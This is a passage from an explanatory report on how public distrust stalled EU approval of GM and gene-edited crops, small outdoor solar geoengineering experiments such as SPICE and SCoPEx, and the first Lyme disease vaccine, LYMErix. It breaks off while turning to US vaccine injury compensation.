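The EU stopped approving new GM crops in October 1998, though no law required it to. Approvals needed the support of national governments, and in June 1999 five of them said they would block new approvals until the EU had rules for tracing and labelling GM food. The EU adopted those rules in 2003 and approved imports of a GM sweetcorn in May 2004. After complaints from the United States, Canada and Argentina, the World Trade Organization ruled in 2006 that the EU had unduly delayed approvals.

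The new system did not restore the market. The EU had approved more than 60 GM crops for import by 2015, but shops sold almost no food with a GM label, according to *Public Acceptance of Plant Biotechnology and GM Crops* (2015). The label was supposed to give shoppers a choice, but supermarkets expected them to read it as a warning and avoided selling anything that needed one. European farm animals still ate imported GM soya, because the rules did not require a label on their meat or milk. Almost nobody applied to grow new GM crops. The EU did approve Amflora, a potato for industrial starch, in 2010. It lasted two seasons, according to *A Universally Acceptable View on the Adoption of Improved Plant Breeding Techniques*.

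### The 2018 ruling on gene editing

Gene editing made the legal position harder to defend. Tools such as CRISPR, which appeared in 2012, can change a few letters of a plant's DNA at a chosen place without adding a gene from another species. Since the mid-twentieth century, breeders had exposed seeds to radiation or chemicals, which cause many random mutations, and kept the plants they liked. The EU's 2001 law on GM organisms exempted those older methods because they had a long safety record.

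Nine French organisations objected to rapeseed bred through mutation to tolerate weedkiller, and their dispute with the French government reached the EU's Court of Justice. In July 2018 the court ruled that the exemption from GM rules covered only older mutation methods, such as radiation. Gene-edited plants therefore had to meet the full rules, even if their only change could have arisen by chance. The judges were interpreting a law written before CRISPR existed, and they had no evidence that editing was more dangerous than radiation.

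In 2021 the European Commission concluded that the 2001 law was "not fit for purpose" for the new techniques (European Commission, *Biotechnologies*). The main reason, according to SCNAT's summary in *EC study on new genomic techniques*, was that regulating similar plants differently may not be justified when their risks are similar. The Commission proposed a new law in 2023, and Parliament and the national governments adopted it on 17 June 2026.

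### The new law and its critics

*Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (European Parliament, 2026) describes how the law divides gene-edited plants into two categories. Category 1 is for plants with a limited number of changes that conventional breeding could also have produced. Once officials have verified this, they treat the plant much like any other. Category 2 is for plants with more complicated changes. These plants still need a risk assessment, authorisation and a label, and national governments can ban farmers from growing them. Scientists can ask for category 1 status before a field trial as well as before a sale, so small experiments should become easier.

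Lawmakers seem to have learned from the GM disputes that a rule should depend more on the finished plant than on the method. But at Parliament's request, plants that tolerate weedkiller or produce a known insecticide are excluded from category 1, the lighter category, however small the genetic change, according to Agriland's *Rules on new genomic techniques adopted by European Parliament*. Those traits dominated the first generation of GM crops, and weedkiller tolerance is the one that harmed wildlife in the British evaluations. The exclusion makes the law less consistent, since breeders can still produce such plants by older methods. However, it may have made the law easier to pass, and it keeps the lighter category open to more popular traits, such as drought resistance.

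Opponents object most strongly to the labelling rules. Bags of category 1 seed must carry a label, and a public database will list the varieties, but food made from them needs no label. *Majority position of EU member states*, by the German GM-free food campaign Ohne Gentechnik, cites a government survey in which 94% of adults wanted such food labelled. After the final vote, a statement in EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026) accused Parliament of failing to protect farmers, consumers and breeders. Critics also point out that laboratories may be unable to reliably detect a small edit, which would make it hard for food companies to guarantee that their products contain no edited ingredients. Supporters of the law could reply that a label gives shoppers no information about safety if the plant is the same as one from ordinary breeding, and that the old label drove GM food out of shops. That argument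 is reasonable as far as risk is concerned, but it does little for people who distrust the industry and want to decide for themselves.

Breeders also worry that a company that patents an edited trait could charge smaller breeders to use it, or refuse to let them. The law requires applicants to declare their patents and sets up a voluntary code on fair licensing, which may not satisfy people who expect companies to act fairly only when the law forces them to. Some scientists think the law is still too strict. *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026) lists the excluded traits and the ban on edited plants in organic farming among its limits, and adds that edited farm animals and microbes still have no separate regulatory route.

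According to the European Commission, the law came into force on 16 July 2026 but will not apply until 17 July 2028. The Commission still has to write the detailed rules for verifying plants. Until the new law applies, the 2001 law still covers every gene-edited plant, including those in field trials. After that, shoppers who want to avoid category 1 plants will mostly have to buy organic food, though the law allows unavoidable traces of these plants even in organic food.

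## Solar geoengineering: small outdoor experiments stopped before they began

Activists who opposed GM crops usually attacked trials that scientists had already planted, while opponents of solar geoengineering have mostly stopped outdoor experiments before they began. Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, but it would do nothing about the carbon dioxide that causes the warming, so even supporters usually describe it as a way to hold temperatures down while countries cut emissions.

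The best-known experiments, in Britain, Sweden and California, carried almost no physical risk, and most objectors did not claim otherwise. They worried that the tests would help lead to solar geoengineering of the whole planet, which is a harder concern to answer than one about the safety of the tests themselves.

### What an outdoor test can measure

The most studied form of solar geoengineering is stratospheric aerosol injection, in which aircraft or balloons would release reflective particles, usually sulphates, about 20 kilometres up. Volcanoes do something similar. When Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines erupted in 1991, it put roughly 15 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, and the world cooled by about half a degree Celsius for a year or so. Another method, marine cloud brightening, would use ships to spray fine droplets of seawater into low clouds. The salt gives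 water vapour more particles to condense on, so the cloud forms more, smaller drops and reflects more light.

Climate models divide the atmosphere into boxes that can be 100 kilometres wide, but a fresh plume of particles is only metres across. Modellers therefore have to supply their own figures for what happens inside the plume, such as how quickly the particles stick together. Clumped particles reflect less light per kilogram and fall sooner, so an error in that rate changes the estimate of how much material a cooling programme would need. Cold, thin, sunlit and moving air is hard to reproduce in a laboratory, so scientists could get better figures by making a small plume outdoors and flying instruments through it.

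A small test can't show whether solar geoengineering would weaken the monsoon. Changes in rainfall would stand out from ordinary weather only if the aerosol release were large and lasted for years, and by then the test would be hard to tell from real use. *A Plan to Answer the Sunlight Reflection Question* (Gruener, 2026) lists 45 research activities that might settle whether the world could ever use aerosol injection responsibly. Gruener, who promotes this research, writes that after six decades nobody knows the answer.

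### SPICE: two bathtubs of water and a patent

The Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering project, or SPICE, had a £1.6 million grant from British research councils, mostly for modelling and laboratory work. Its engineers also planned to fly a helium balloon in October 2011 from a disused airstrip at Sculthorpe in Norfolk, according to the ETC Group (2011), an environmental organisation that campaigned against the flight. The balloon would hold up a one-kilometre hose, and a pump would send about 150 litres of water through it into the air. The engineers wanted to see how the balloon and hose moved in the wind, to check their computer models of a balloon 20 kilometres up. A member of the team wrote in The Conversation that nobody should trust such models before comparing them with real tests.

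Sixty organisations signed a petition against the flight, according to Scientific American's *U.K. Geoengineering Tests Delayed until Spring*. In the *SPICE Opposition Letter* (2011), objectors accepted that the hose would spray only water but said that its "sole purpose is to engineer the hardware" for spraying chemicals later. They called the research a distraction from cutting emissions and argued that Britain could not credibly help to lead United Nations talks on geoengineering while paying for the equipment. Countries at those talks had agreed in 2010 to hold off on geoengineering, apart from small studies in a controlled setting, and the objectors thought an outdoor hose test did not qualify.

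The main funder delayed the flight by six months for more consultation. But the government refused to suspend the project and rejected each of the objectors' arguments, according to *UK Government Rejects Call to Suspend SPICE* (2011), a blog post that supported the decision. At the end of 2011, the flight was still likely to happen.

The team cancelled it in May 2012. The project's leader, Matthew Watson, gave his reasons in a personal statement, which Stephen Salter (2012), an engineer at the University of Edinburgh, reproduced in an online reply. Watson thought the test premature because no international rules existed for such research. He was also unhappy about a patent application for a system to disperse particles from a balloon. Hugh Hunt, an engineer on the team, and Peter Davidson, who had been a mentor at the funding workshop that produced SPICE, had filed it before anyone proposed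 the project, but most of the team learned the details only a year into the work. Cressey reported in *Canceled* that Davidson had told the funder he might own some intellectual property, and that Hunt expected no income from the patent and would give any to charity. Nobody had suggested that either man acted improperly.

Salter thought the patent was a poor reason to cancel. He correctly pointed out that a patent does not stop other people doing research, that this one covered solid particles whereas SPICE would have used water, and that the team could have pumped the water up without letting any out. But even if nothing was wrong with the patent, outsiders had a fair reason for distrust, because the objectors had said that the flight was really about developing hardware, and two people connected with the project had tried to patent that kind of hardware.

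The protests probably contributed to the cancellation by causing the delay. The engineers needed the wind data while they were still building their models, so Watson thought another postponement would amount to cancelling. The rest of SPICE carried on, but the team member writing in The Conversation called the loss of the data a significant challenge for the engineers. They started looking for substitutes, such as kite flights and laboratory measurements.

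### SCoPEx: a flight that would have released nothing

Harvard's Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment, or SCoPEx, was more ambitious. A balloon with propellers would have risen to about 20 kilometres and released between 100 grams and 2 kilograms of mineral dust, probably chalk, in a plume about a kilometre long. The balloon would then have flown back through the plume while instruments measured how the particles spread, scattered light and changed the air's chemistry. The scientists were interested in chalk because it might damage the ozone layer less than sulphates. Two kilograms of chalk spread through that much air would not have endangered anyone below.

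The flight planned for June 2021 near Kiruna was only meant to test the balloon's equipment. In February the Saami Council and three Swedish environmental groups wrote to object. They said Harvard had arranged the flight with the Swedish Space Corporation without talking to the Swedish government, Swedish scientists or the Saami. Harvard had set up an independent committee to advise on the project's ethics and public consultation, but it had no Swedish member. The groups also argued that aerosol injection could have catastrophic effects and would give governments an excuse to keep burning fossil fuels.

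By the end of March 2021, the Swedish Space Corporation had pulled out and the committee had advised Harvard to wait until it had consulted people in Sweden. The balloon was never launched. In March 2024 Harvard announced the experiment was over, and Frank Keutsch, the chemist who led it, said he wanted to pursue other research. David Keith, the project's best-known scientist, had left for the University of Chicago the year before. The opposition clearly stopped the 2021 flight, but the project may have ended in 2024 partly because its leaders had moved on.

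Harvard's team could reasonably say that a flight that releases nothing needs no more consultation than a weather balloon. But the Saami Council objected to the whole programme, and the test was the first time anyone needed its region's cooperation. If the Council had waited to object until a flight was going to release chalk, Harvard would already have had a working balloon and more reason to go ahead.

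### Alameda: salt spray on an aircraft carrier

The Californian experiment did begin. In April 2024, researchers from the University of Washington started spraying salt water from the deck of the USS Hornet, a retired aircraft carrier that is now a museum in Alameda, on San Francisco Bay. They wanted to know whether the salt particles from their machine stayed the size needed for cloud brightening as they drifted along the deck, and did not intend to brighten any clouds.

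The researchers had kept their plans quiet to avoid a backlash, and city leaders complained that nobody had told them. In May the city ordered a halt, saying that the spraying broke the terms of the museum's lease, and hired consultants to assess the spraying. The consultants found that the spray posed no measurable health risk to people nearby and no significant risk to wildlife. The council still voted unanimously in June against letting the experiment resume. Several members were angry about the secrecy, and some saw no reason for their city to go first.

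The consultants' findings on health therefore did not decide the matter. The following year, journalists obtained documents showing that the team had been planning a later test over about 10,000 square kilometres of ocean, so residents who suspected that the machine on the deck was a first step were right. Openness might have won the council over, though the SPICE and SCoPEx teams had announced their plans well in advance and their experiments were stopped too.

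### The argument that research leads to use

Critics have a serious case for stopping even harmless experiments. One of their fears is that the prospect of a cheap way to cool the planet will weaken the will to cut emissions. In July 2026 a former adviser to President Trump gave this fear some support by saying that the research might offer fossil fuels a temporary lifeline (Hiar, 2026, *Trump ally floats Republican pitch for sun-blocking technologies*).

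In most experiments with ordinary people, learning about solar geoengineering has not weakened support for cutting emissions. In 2016 Christine Merk and colleagues reported a German study in which more than 650 people could spend money on offsetting carbon emissions. Those who had learned about aerosol injection spent more than those who had not, apparently because the idea alarmed them. In an American study, hearing about solar geoengineering did not make people less likely to vote for an imaginary carbon tax. But a 2017 study of carbon removal, which takes carbon dioxide back out of the air, found that learning about it made some people less worried about climate change and so less supportive of cutting emissions. People may worry less when a technology sounds like a cure than when it sounds like a desperate measure. If so, solar geoengineering could start to weaken support for cutting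 emissions as it becomes more familiar and sounds less desperate. The critics are also mainly concerned with how oil companies, finance ministers and others like them would react, which these studies cannot show.

Critics also expect research to create a group of people who want the technology used, as scientists build careers on it, engineers file patents and companies raise money. Young (2026), in *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles*, reports that the start-up Stardust wants governments as its customers, so its investors will need at least one government to buy. Critics expect each experiment to be only slightly larger than the last, so that no one ever has to make an obvious decision to cool the planet. Some critics of AI safety work make a similar argument about research that also makes AI more capable.

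Finally, the people who would live with the results have little say. Aerosol injection could change rainfall over India or West Africa, but most of the laboratories are in rich countries. A council in Norfolk or Alameda that approves a hose or a sprayer cannot consent on behalf of farmers who depend on the monsoon. Heatmap's *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) reports that hundreds of researchers have signed the Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement, which calls for an end to public funding of the research.

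Some recent evidence supports the critics' view that research and deployment are hard to separate. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funded three simulated negotiations over aerosol injection, in which 35 academics, policy experts and campaigners played governments and other parties. ARIA's *Who decides?* (2026) reports that none produced an agreement. Players representing states used the unclear line between research and deployment to protect their own experiments. Real diplomats might behave better. ARIA funds outdoor experiments itself, so it had no reason to want this result.

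The argument that research makes use more likely applies to modelling as well as outdoor tests, but most campaigns against the tests have not asked for modelling to stop. Modelling also creates careers, patents and expectations, and it continued in SPICE after the balloon test was cancelled. If the argument is right, stopping only outdoor tests leaves most of the pressure towards use in place and makes the models less reliable. The Non-Use Agreement is more consistent because it would end public funding for both, but private funding would remain.

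### If someone else goes first

Supporters of research reply that ignorance will be dangerous if someone uses the technology anyway. If a country's harvest failed after a neighbour started spraying, its government would need to know whether the spraying was the cause. Trish Lavery, who led a study of possible futures for ARIA, said that even a country that never wants geoengineering "might want to know what it means if it's done to you".

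How much this matters depends on how likely someone is to deploy solar geoengineering. Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) reports a researcher's finding that a rogue actor is unlikely to take control of the Earth's temperature. That weakens the reply, but it does not rule out deployment by a powerful government. Lazard (2026), in *Planetary Power*, warns that states and companies increasingly treat the technology as a source of strategic advantage, while the rules lag behind.

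The reply is also stronger for some experiments than for others. SCoPEx would have measured what particles do to the air, which would help both a country that wanted to spray and one that wanted to assess the damage. SPICE's hose was a model of delivery equipment, so it would mainly have helped someone who wanted to spray. The British government's assurance that such research "is not a first step to deployment" was hard to believe in that case. Watson noted, however, that aircraft could already carry sulphur dioxide to the stratosphere, so nobody needed the hose to start spraying.

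Small private releases have gone ahead. In 2022 the American start-up Make Sunsets launched balloons in Mexico that each held a few grams of sulphur dioxide, with no instruments to show whether they reached the stratosphere. Mexico responded by announcing a ban, and the company moved its launches to the United States, where it sells "cooling credits". The US Environmental Protection Agency demanded details of its work in April 2025. In *Dim the sun, seed the clouds* (2026), a columnist for The Malta Independent describes being one of about 1,000 people who gave $1 to dim the sun slightly, in 2025 and again in 2026.

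In September 2022 an independent researcher, Andrew Lockley, released about 400 grams of sulphur dioxide from a balloon launched in southern England. The project, which he called SATAN, was mainly a test of the balloon's cheap design.

| Project | What it released or planned to release | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SPICE | 150 litres of water at 1 km | Team cancelled it in 2012 |
| SCoPEx equipment flight | Nothing | Stopped in 2021 |
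| SCoPEx main experiment | Up to 2 kg of mineral dust at about 20 km | Harvard ended it in 2024 |
| Alameda | Salt spray from a ship's deck | Began, then city stopped it in 2024 |
| Make Sunsets | A few grams of sulphur dioxide in each early balloon | Went ahead from 2022 |
| SATAN | About 400 g of sulphur dioxide in the stratosphere | Went ahead in 2022 |

The projects that went ahead were the ones that released sulphur dioxide, and they had less outside scrutiny than SPICE or SCoPEx. The amounts released were far too small to affect the climate, and the launches added little to what scientists know. Neither Make Sunsets nor Lockley was waiting for Harvard's data, and both would probably have launched anyway, so the opponents of open research are not to blame. But the pattern does show that public opposition can stop groups that rely on outside support. A university team depends on funders,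 launch companies and landlords, any of whom may withdraw when people complain, while someone with a balloon and a gas cylinder needs none of them.

### American bans and chemtrails

Tennessee banned solar geoengineering in 2024, and Florida and Louisiana followed in 2025. Florida's law prohibits releasing any substance into the air for the "express purpose" of changing the weather, the climate or the strength of sunlight. Offenders face up to five years in prison. The Federation of American Scientists' *Conspiracy Theories Should Not Dictate Research* (2026) counts 70 more bills introduced in 29 states in the latest legislative session, only one of which became law.

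The Federation, which supports the research, blames misinformation, especially the belief that the white lines behind aircraft are "chemtrails" of secretly sprayed chemicals. The lines are mostly ice, formed when water vapour from the engines freezes. In a 2016 survey, about one American in ten called the chemtrail story completely true, and at least another two in ten thought it somewhat true. During Tennessee's debate, one state senator said the spraying had been going on for a long time. Florida's law requires the state to collect reports from residents who think they have seen geoengineering. A campaign called the GeoFight is using lawsuits, donations and social media to turn more Republicans against the technology, according to Hiar (2026), *How a conspiracy-fueled campaign could turn Republicans against weather modification*.

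This opposition has little in common with the Saami Council's. The Council knew what Harvard planned and rejected it, while chemtrail believers think officials are already spraying and lying about it. A published safety assessment is unlikely to persuade them. When researchers start an experiment in secret, as they did in Alameda, they give these believers a real example to point to.

The bans have probably had little effect so far, because nobody was doing solar geoengineering in Florida when it passed its law. Their effect on future research is harder to predict. Florida's law, read strictly, might not cover a test like SPICE, which aimed to measure how a hose moved, not to change the weather. But because the penalty is prison, few university lawyers would want to rely on that reading.

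One Alaskan borough has chosen to require permits instead. In the summer of 2026, a cloud-seeding company surprised the town of Homer by testing ways to make rain there. On 20 October, the Kenai Peninsula Borough, which includes Homer, passed a law that requires anyone who wants to modify the weather or climate to disclose the plan and get permission, and fines those who don't. The Federation of American Scientists' *Climate Permitting Works* (2026) calls this the first law of its kind and contrasts it with the cancellation in Alameda. But the law has no detailed standard for granting permits, so a hostile assembly could refuse them all. The Federation also says that Americans prefer strictly supervised research to a ban by eight to one, but the evidence it links to is an Instagram video.

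### ARIA's attempt to ask first

Outside the state legislatures, the research has become more respectable. More than 250 people attended a closed-door geoengineering summit in Reykjavik in October 2026. Some mainstream environmental groups have started to call openly for more research, according to Hiar (2026) in *Behind closed doors, the politics of solar geoengineering are shifting*.

The largest public programme is British. ARIA's *Exploring Climate Cooling* describes a £56.8 million programme with 22 research teams, five of which plan outdoor experiments. The experiments' effects must disappear within 24 hours or be fully reversible, and the experiments cannot release anything toxic. Before each one, independent assessors publish a report on its legality and environmental impact, and the team must consult people nearby and let them help design it. An outside committee then advises ARIA's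 chief executive, who makes the decision and must publicly explain any departure from the advice.

Some of these rules seem to respond to the earlier failures. Every team has signed a pledge to publish its data and to let other researchers use its patents for free, which should prevent a repeat of the SPICE dispute. The committee includes Jack Stilgoe, who wrote a book about SPICE. According to ARIA's *Programme oversight + governance*, an experiment goes on hold if local support is insufficient. This is weaker than the veto Finland gave to towns that might host nuclear waste, because ARIA decides how much support is enough. The rules also give no say to people in other countries whose rainfall might change if governments eventually used the technology.

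The first outdoor experiment started in Arctic Canada in January 2026. Its team pumps seawater onto sea ice in winter, where it freezes and thickens the ice. The experiment covers 0.1 square kilometres at first. ARIA's chief executive, Ilan Gur, wrote in his letter approving the funding (ARIA, 2025) that the two Inuit communities involved had consented. He also told the team to explain to the communities how they could withdraw their consent, and told ARIA's staff to seek the views of national and international Inuit organisations, which had not yet agreed.

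Thickening ice is less controversial than spraying particles, so this was a fairly easy start. The British experiments will be a better test of whether consultation works. One team hopes to use drones in the winter of 2027 to give an electric charge to a patch of fog the size of a football field. Another wants to spray seawater for five to ten minutes at a time, in 2028 at the earliest. The experiment closest to SCoPEx would send milligrams of mineral dust into the stratosphere on a glider, in Britain or abroad, and bring it all back in its container. The dust may include limestone, which is chemically almost the same as chalk, so scientists could learn some of what they would have learned if Harvard's balloon had flown. ARIA has not yet confirmed a site in Britain for any of these experiments.

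## The first Lyme disease vaccine: withdrawn without a ban

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) licensed LYMErix, the first vaccine against Lyme disease, in December 1998, and its manufacturer, SmithKline Beecham, sold about $40 million worth in 1999. In early 2002 the company, by then part of GlaxoSmithKline, stopped selling the vaccine, although no regulator had banned it. The company expected fewer than 10,000 people to ask for it that year. Neergaard (2002) reported in *Lyme Vaccine Pulled Off Market* that the FDA had found no proof that the vaccine was dangerous and had not told the company to stop selling it.

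The effect of distrust on LYMErix's withdrawal is unusually hard to isolate because the vaccine also had a lukewarm official recommendation, an awkward dosing schedule and a small market. Its supporters often blame the withdrawal on unfounded fears and lawsuits.

### A vaccine that worked inside the tick

Ticks carry the bacterium that causes Lyme disease. The illness usually starts with a spreading rash, and antibiotics cure most people. Without treatment, some develop arthritis, facial paralysis or heart problems.

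LYMErix contained OspA, a protein from the outer surface of the Lyme bacterium, and recipients made antibodies against it. When a tick bit them, it swallowed the antibodies with their blood, and the antibodies stopped the bacteria in the tick's gut from reaching the person. This worked only if the blood contained plenty of antibodies at the time of the bite, so people would probably have needed boosters.

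SmithKline Beecham tested the vaccine on 10,936 volunteers in parts of the United States where Lyme disease was common. Half received the vaccine and half a placebo, with injections at the start, after one month and after a year. In the first year, 22 vaccinated people and 43 in the placebo group developed definite Lyme disease, an efficacy of 49%. In the second year, after the third injection, the numbers were 16 and 66. Because the groups were almost the same size,

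efficacy = 1 − 16 ÷ 66 = 76%

Someone who started the injections in spring therefore had only about half protection during the first summer.

### Why scientists worried about arthritis

A few Lyme patients still have swollen joints long after antibiotics seem to have cleared the infection. In the 1990s, researchers found that these patients often had particular variants of an immune gene, and that their immune systems reacted strongly to OspA, the protein in the vaccine.

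In July 1998, a team that included Allen Steere, who also led the LYMErix trial, proposed an explanation in *Science*. The team had noticed that part of OspA resembled part of LFA-1, a protein on human white blood cells. *The year that shaped the outcome of the OspA vaccine* (Dattwyler and Gomes-Solecki, 2022) reports that the two sequences match at five of nine positions. Immune cells from the joints of six of eleven patients reacted to the OspA fragment, and cells from five of those six also reacted to the human one. The immune system may have learned to attack OspA and then kept attacking the joint by mistake. If so, a vaccine made of OspA might start the same process in genetically susceptible people.

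The theory was plausible in 1998 because it explained why the arthritis outlasted the infection and affected only some people, and nobody had long-term data on the vaccine. Steere raised the problem that May with the FDA's advisers, who had not been briefed on it. They still recommended approval, with what their chair called "such ambivalence and a stack of provisos".

Later experiments weakened the theory. *Lessons Unlearned* (Nagra, Biddle and colleagues, 2026) reports that the human fragment stimulates the relevant immune cells only weakly. Other researchers found that such cells react to many human proteins without causing disease. OspA may still play a part in arthritis after an infection. Harvard Gazette's *The case of the missing Lyme vaccine* (2023) describes the reaction to it as one part of an excessive inflammatory response. But OspA in a vaccine, without the infection, would not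 necessarily have the same effect.

### What the safety reviews found

The LYMErix trial found no significant difference in arthritis between the two groups. However, its entry criteria were meant to exclude people with joint swelling, and it was too small to detect a rare harm. If the vaccine caused arthritis in one person in 20,000, the chance of even one such case among the 5,469 vaccinated volunteers was only about one in four.

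After the vaccine's approval, regulators monitored its safety mainly through the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System, to which anyone can report an illness that follows a vaccination. *Adverse event reports following vaccination for Lyme disease* (Lathrop, Ball and colleagues, 2002) counted 905 reports by the end of July 2000, when the manufacturer had distributed more than 1.4 million doses. Fifty-nine reports mentioned arthritis, 34 joint swelling and nine rheumatoid arthritis. Of the 905 reports, 66 were serious, including four deaths. Autopsies attributed two of the deaths to heart disease.

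FDA's *LYMErix Safety Data Reported to the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System* extended the count to October 2000 and found 1,048 reports, of which 85 were serious and 133 fell into the three arthritis categories. Neither review found that arthritis tended to start at a particular time after an injection, a pattern that would have suggested an immune reaction. The FDA noticed more arthritis reports after the second dose than after the first. This may have been because people waited eleven months after the second dose for their next injection, but only one month after the first, which left more time for arthritis to appear by chance.

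The 59 arthritis reports are weaker evidence of the vaccine's safety than Nagra and colleagues suggest. They argue that the reports were reassuring, because more than 2,000 people in a group this large would have developed arthritis anyway. But if there were that many cases, doctors and patients left almost all of them unreported, and the reporting system could easily have missed some that the vaccine caused.

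A 2009 study provided better evidence. Researchers tested the genes of people who had developed arthritis after LYMErix and found no excess of the suspect variants. They concluded that the vaccine was not a major factor in the arthritis. When planning this research, the FDA had warned that a study with so few cases would probably detect only a very strong risk. The evidence therefore makes a large danger very unlikely but cannot rule out a tiny one.

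The manufacturer had also agreed to track members of a New England health plan who took the vaccine, but too few did to give clear results. Opposition to the vaccine had helped to keep uptake low, and so contributed to this loss of safety research. At an FDA hearing in January 2001, the Lyme researcher Benjamin Luft complained that "no one is giving us data".

### Why people stopped buying it

Doctors had little official encouragement to offer LYMErix. In CDC's *Recommendations for the Use of Lyme Disease Vaccine* (1999), the government's vaccine advisory committee wrote that people aged 15 to 70 with frequent or prolonged exposure to ticks "should" consider it, and that those with less exposure "may". Some committee members saw LYMErix as a "yuppie vaccine" for worried suburbanites. Stanley Plotkin, a vaccine scientist who had worked for a rival manufacturer, told E&E News that this "faint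 praise" had "damned the vaccine".

The committee had reasons for caution. Lyme disease was rare in most of the country and usually curable, and the manufacturer had not yet shown that the vaccine worked in children. The disease does not spread between people, so vaccinating one person does not protect others. Economic studies cited by Nagra and colleagues found that vaccination was worth its cost only where more than about 1% of people caught the disease each year.

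Price and inconvenience also counted against the vaccine. Each dose cost roughly $50 to $60, and full protection took three doses over a year. Pharmacist's Letter's *Lymerix is off the market* listed the expense, modest efficacy, little demand in most states, and bad press.

*The Rise and Fall of the Lyme Disease Vaccines* (Aronowitz, 2012) describes how patient groups that might have promoted the vaccine turned against it. Many activists believed that Lyme disease was often chronic and hard to treat, while most specialists thought a short course of antibiotics usually cured it. The vaccine trial used the specialists' narrow definition of the disease, so its success seemed to support their view. Experts had also changed the standard blood test so that vaccinated people would not test positive, and activists feared that this would deny some patients a diagnosis. The president of the Lyme Disease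 Foundation, which had received money from the manufacturer, spoke in favor of the vaccine in 1998 but demanded its immediate recall in 2001.

About twenty people told the 2001 hearing that the vaccine had seriously harmed them. According to one witness, volunteers in the trial had signed a form that mentioned a theoretical risk of arthritis, but the label for ordinary patients left it out. This gave the manufacturer's critics a good argument. The company thought a warning unnecessary because the trial had found no such effect, but people who already suspected a cover-up were unlikely to accept that explanation.

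Newspapers and television carried the stories of people who blamed the vaccine for their illnesses. The manufacturer's advertising may have made matters worse, because it tried to sell the vaccine by making people more afraid of Lyme disease. Aronowitz argues that a product sold to relieve fear is especially vulnerable once people start to fear the product. The timing was also poor, since a 1998 paper had falsely linked another vaccine to autism, and in 1999 a rotavirus vaccine left the market because it caused a dangerous bowel condition in some babies.

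In December 1999, lawyers for about 400 people filed a class action over arthritis that they attributed to LYMErix. The 2003 settlement paid the lawyers' fees but no damages to patients, and the company promised to discuss the risk on the label if it ever sold the vaccine again. The company also settled some individual injury claims separately, and its lawyers said this was to avoid the expense and uncertainty of a trial. Stephen Sheller, one of the patients' lawyers, says in *Controversy over defunct Lyme vaccine continues* (Sheller and Plotkin, 2013) that hundreds of people received significant compensation, and that the original lawsuit was meant only to remove the vaccine from sale or make the label reflect its side effects.

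### How much of the fall was distrust?

Plotkin blames both the weak recommendation and misinformation, while GlaxoSmithKline gave its reason as "commercial considerations", which could include the effects of both.

The best evidence that distrust reduced demand is how quickly sales fell. The three-dose schedule and the weak recommendation were already in place in 1999, when the vaccine sold well, so they can explain why the market was small but not why it almost disappeared by 2002. Sales would probably have fallen somewhat anyway, because the people most worried about ticks were likely to buy the vaccine first.

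The rival vaccine, ImuLyme, is evidence for the commercial explanation. In a trial of 10,305 people, it had an efficacy of 92% after the third dose, but its manufacturer never applied for a licence. The scientist who led the trial thought the company expected sales to be too low to cover its costs. Plotkin thought poor record-keeping would have made approval difficult, and Nagra and colleagues gave more weight to the arthritis theory. If the trial's leader was right, at least one company doubted the market for a Lyme vaccine before most of the controversy over LYMErix.

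Distrust probably made a vaccine with modest sales unprofitable. A stronger recommendation might have kept it on sale despite the lawsuits. Without the lawsuits, it might have survived as a niche vaccine for people who work outdoors.

### How many cases it might have prevented

Lyme disease rarely kills, so it makes more sense to count cases than life years:

cases prevented a year = people protected × yearly risk without the vaccine × efficacy

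The company distributed 1.45 million doses, enough for about 480,000 people to have three each. Suppose that 500,000 people had kept up their protection with boosters, that efficacy had stayed at 76%, and that vaccinated people had taken as much care to avoid ticks as before. The highest risk in the table, 1.2% a year, comes from the placebo group in the second year of the trial. The lower risks are guesses for people in safer places. The first row uses the top of the manufacturer's forecast for 2002.

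| People protected | Yearly risk without the vaccine | Cases prevented a year | Cases prevented over 24 years |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10,000 | 1.2% | 91 | 2,200 |
| 500,000 | 0.1% | 380 | 9,100 |
| 500,000 | 0.5% | 1,900 | 46,000 |
| 500,000 | 1.2% | 4,560 | 109,000 |

The first row is roughly what people lost when the company stopped selling the vaccine, given how few still wanted it. The other rows also include the loss from the earlier fall in demand. If distrust caused only half of that fall, it caused only about half of the resulting loss. Even the largest yearly figure is about 1% of the 476,000 Lyme diagnoses Americans now receive each year, though some of those diagnoses are probably wrong.

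### A new candidate after 24 years

People have had no Lyme vaccine since February 2002, although vets can still vaccinate dogs. Pfizer and the French company Valneva have developed a new one, VLA15, which also uses OspA. It covers six types of the protein, so it should work against both European and American strains. Its designers replaced the fragment that resembled the human protein, even though little of the evidence against that fragment had held up.

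The companies announced the results of their main trial in March 2026. It had enrolled 9,437 people aged five and over, and the vaccine's efficacy after four doses was 73.2%. But the 95% confidence interval was wide, from 15.8% to 93.5%, because few participants caught Lyme disease. This was partly because the companies had removed many people from the trial after problems at American sites. The main analysis missed the companies' target of at least 20% for the lower end of the interval, but a second planned analysis met it. The companies reported no serious side effects from the vaccine.

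Pfizer still planned to seek FDA approval, according to Nautilus' *Why We Don't Have a Lyme Disease Vaccine* (2026). The European Medicines Agency accepted an application for review in August, according to Everson's *Pfizer and Valneva's application for Lyme disease vaccine candidate validated by EMA* (2026). Approval would not guarantee demand, since the share of American health workers willing to recommend a Lyme vaccine fell from 73% in 2018 to 68% in 2022, mostly because of concerns about safety.

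### Paying for injuries without proving fault

When LYMErix went on sale, the United States already had a way to protect vaccine makers from lawsuits. In 1982 a television documentary linked the whooping cough part of DTP, a combined childhood vaccine, to brain damage. Later research found that some of the affected children had a genetic form of epilepsy. Suits against DTP manufacturers rose from nine between 1978 and 1981 to more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s. Two of the three American manufacturers left the market. The third, Lederle, estimated its potential liability at 200 times its annual sales of the vaccine. When Lederle had production problems in 1984, doctors ran short of it.

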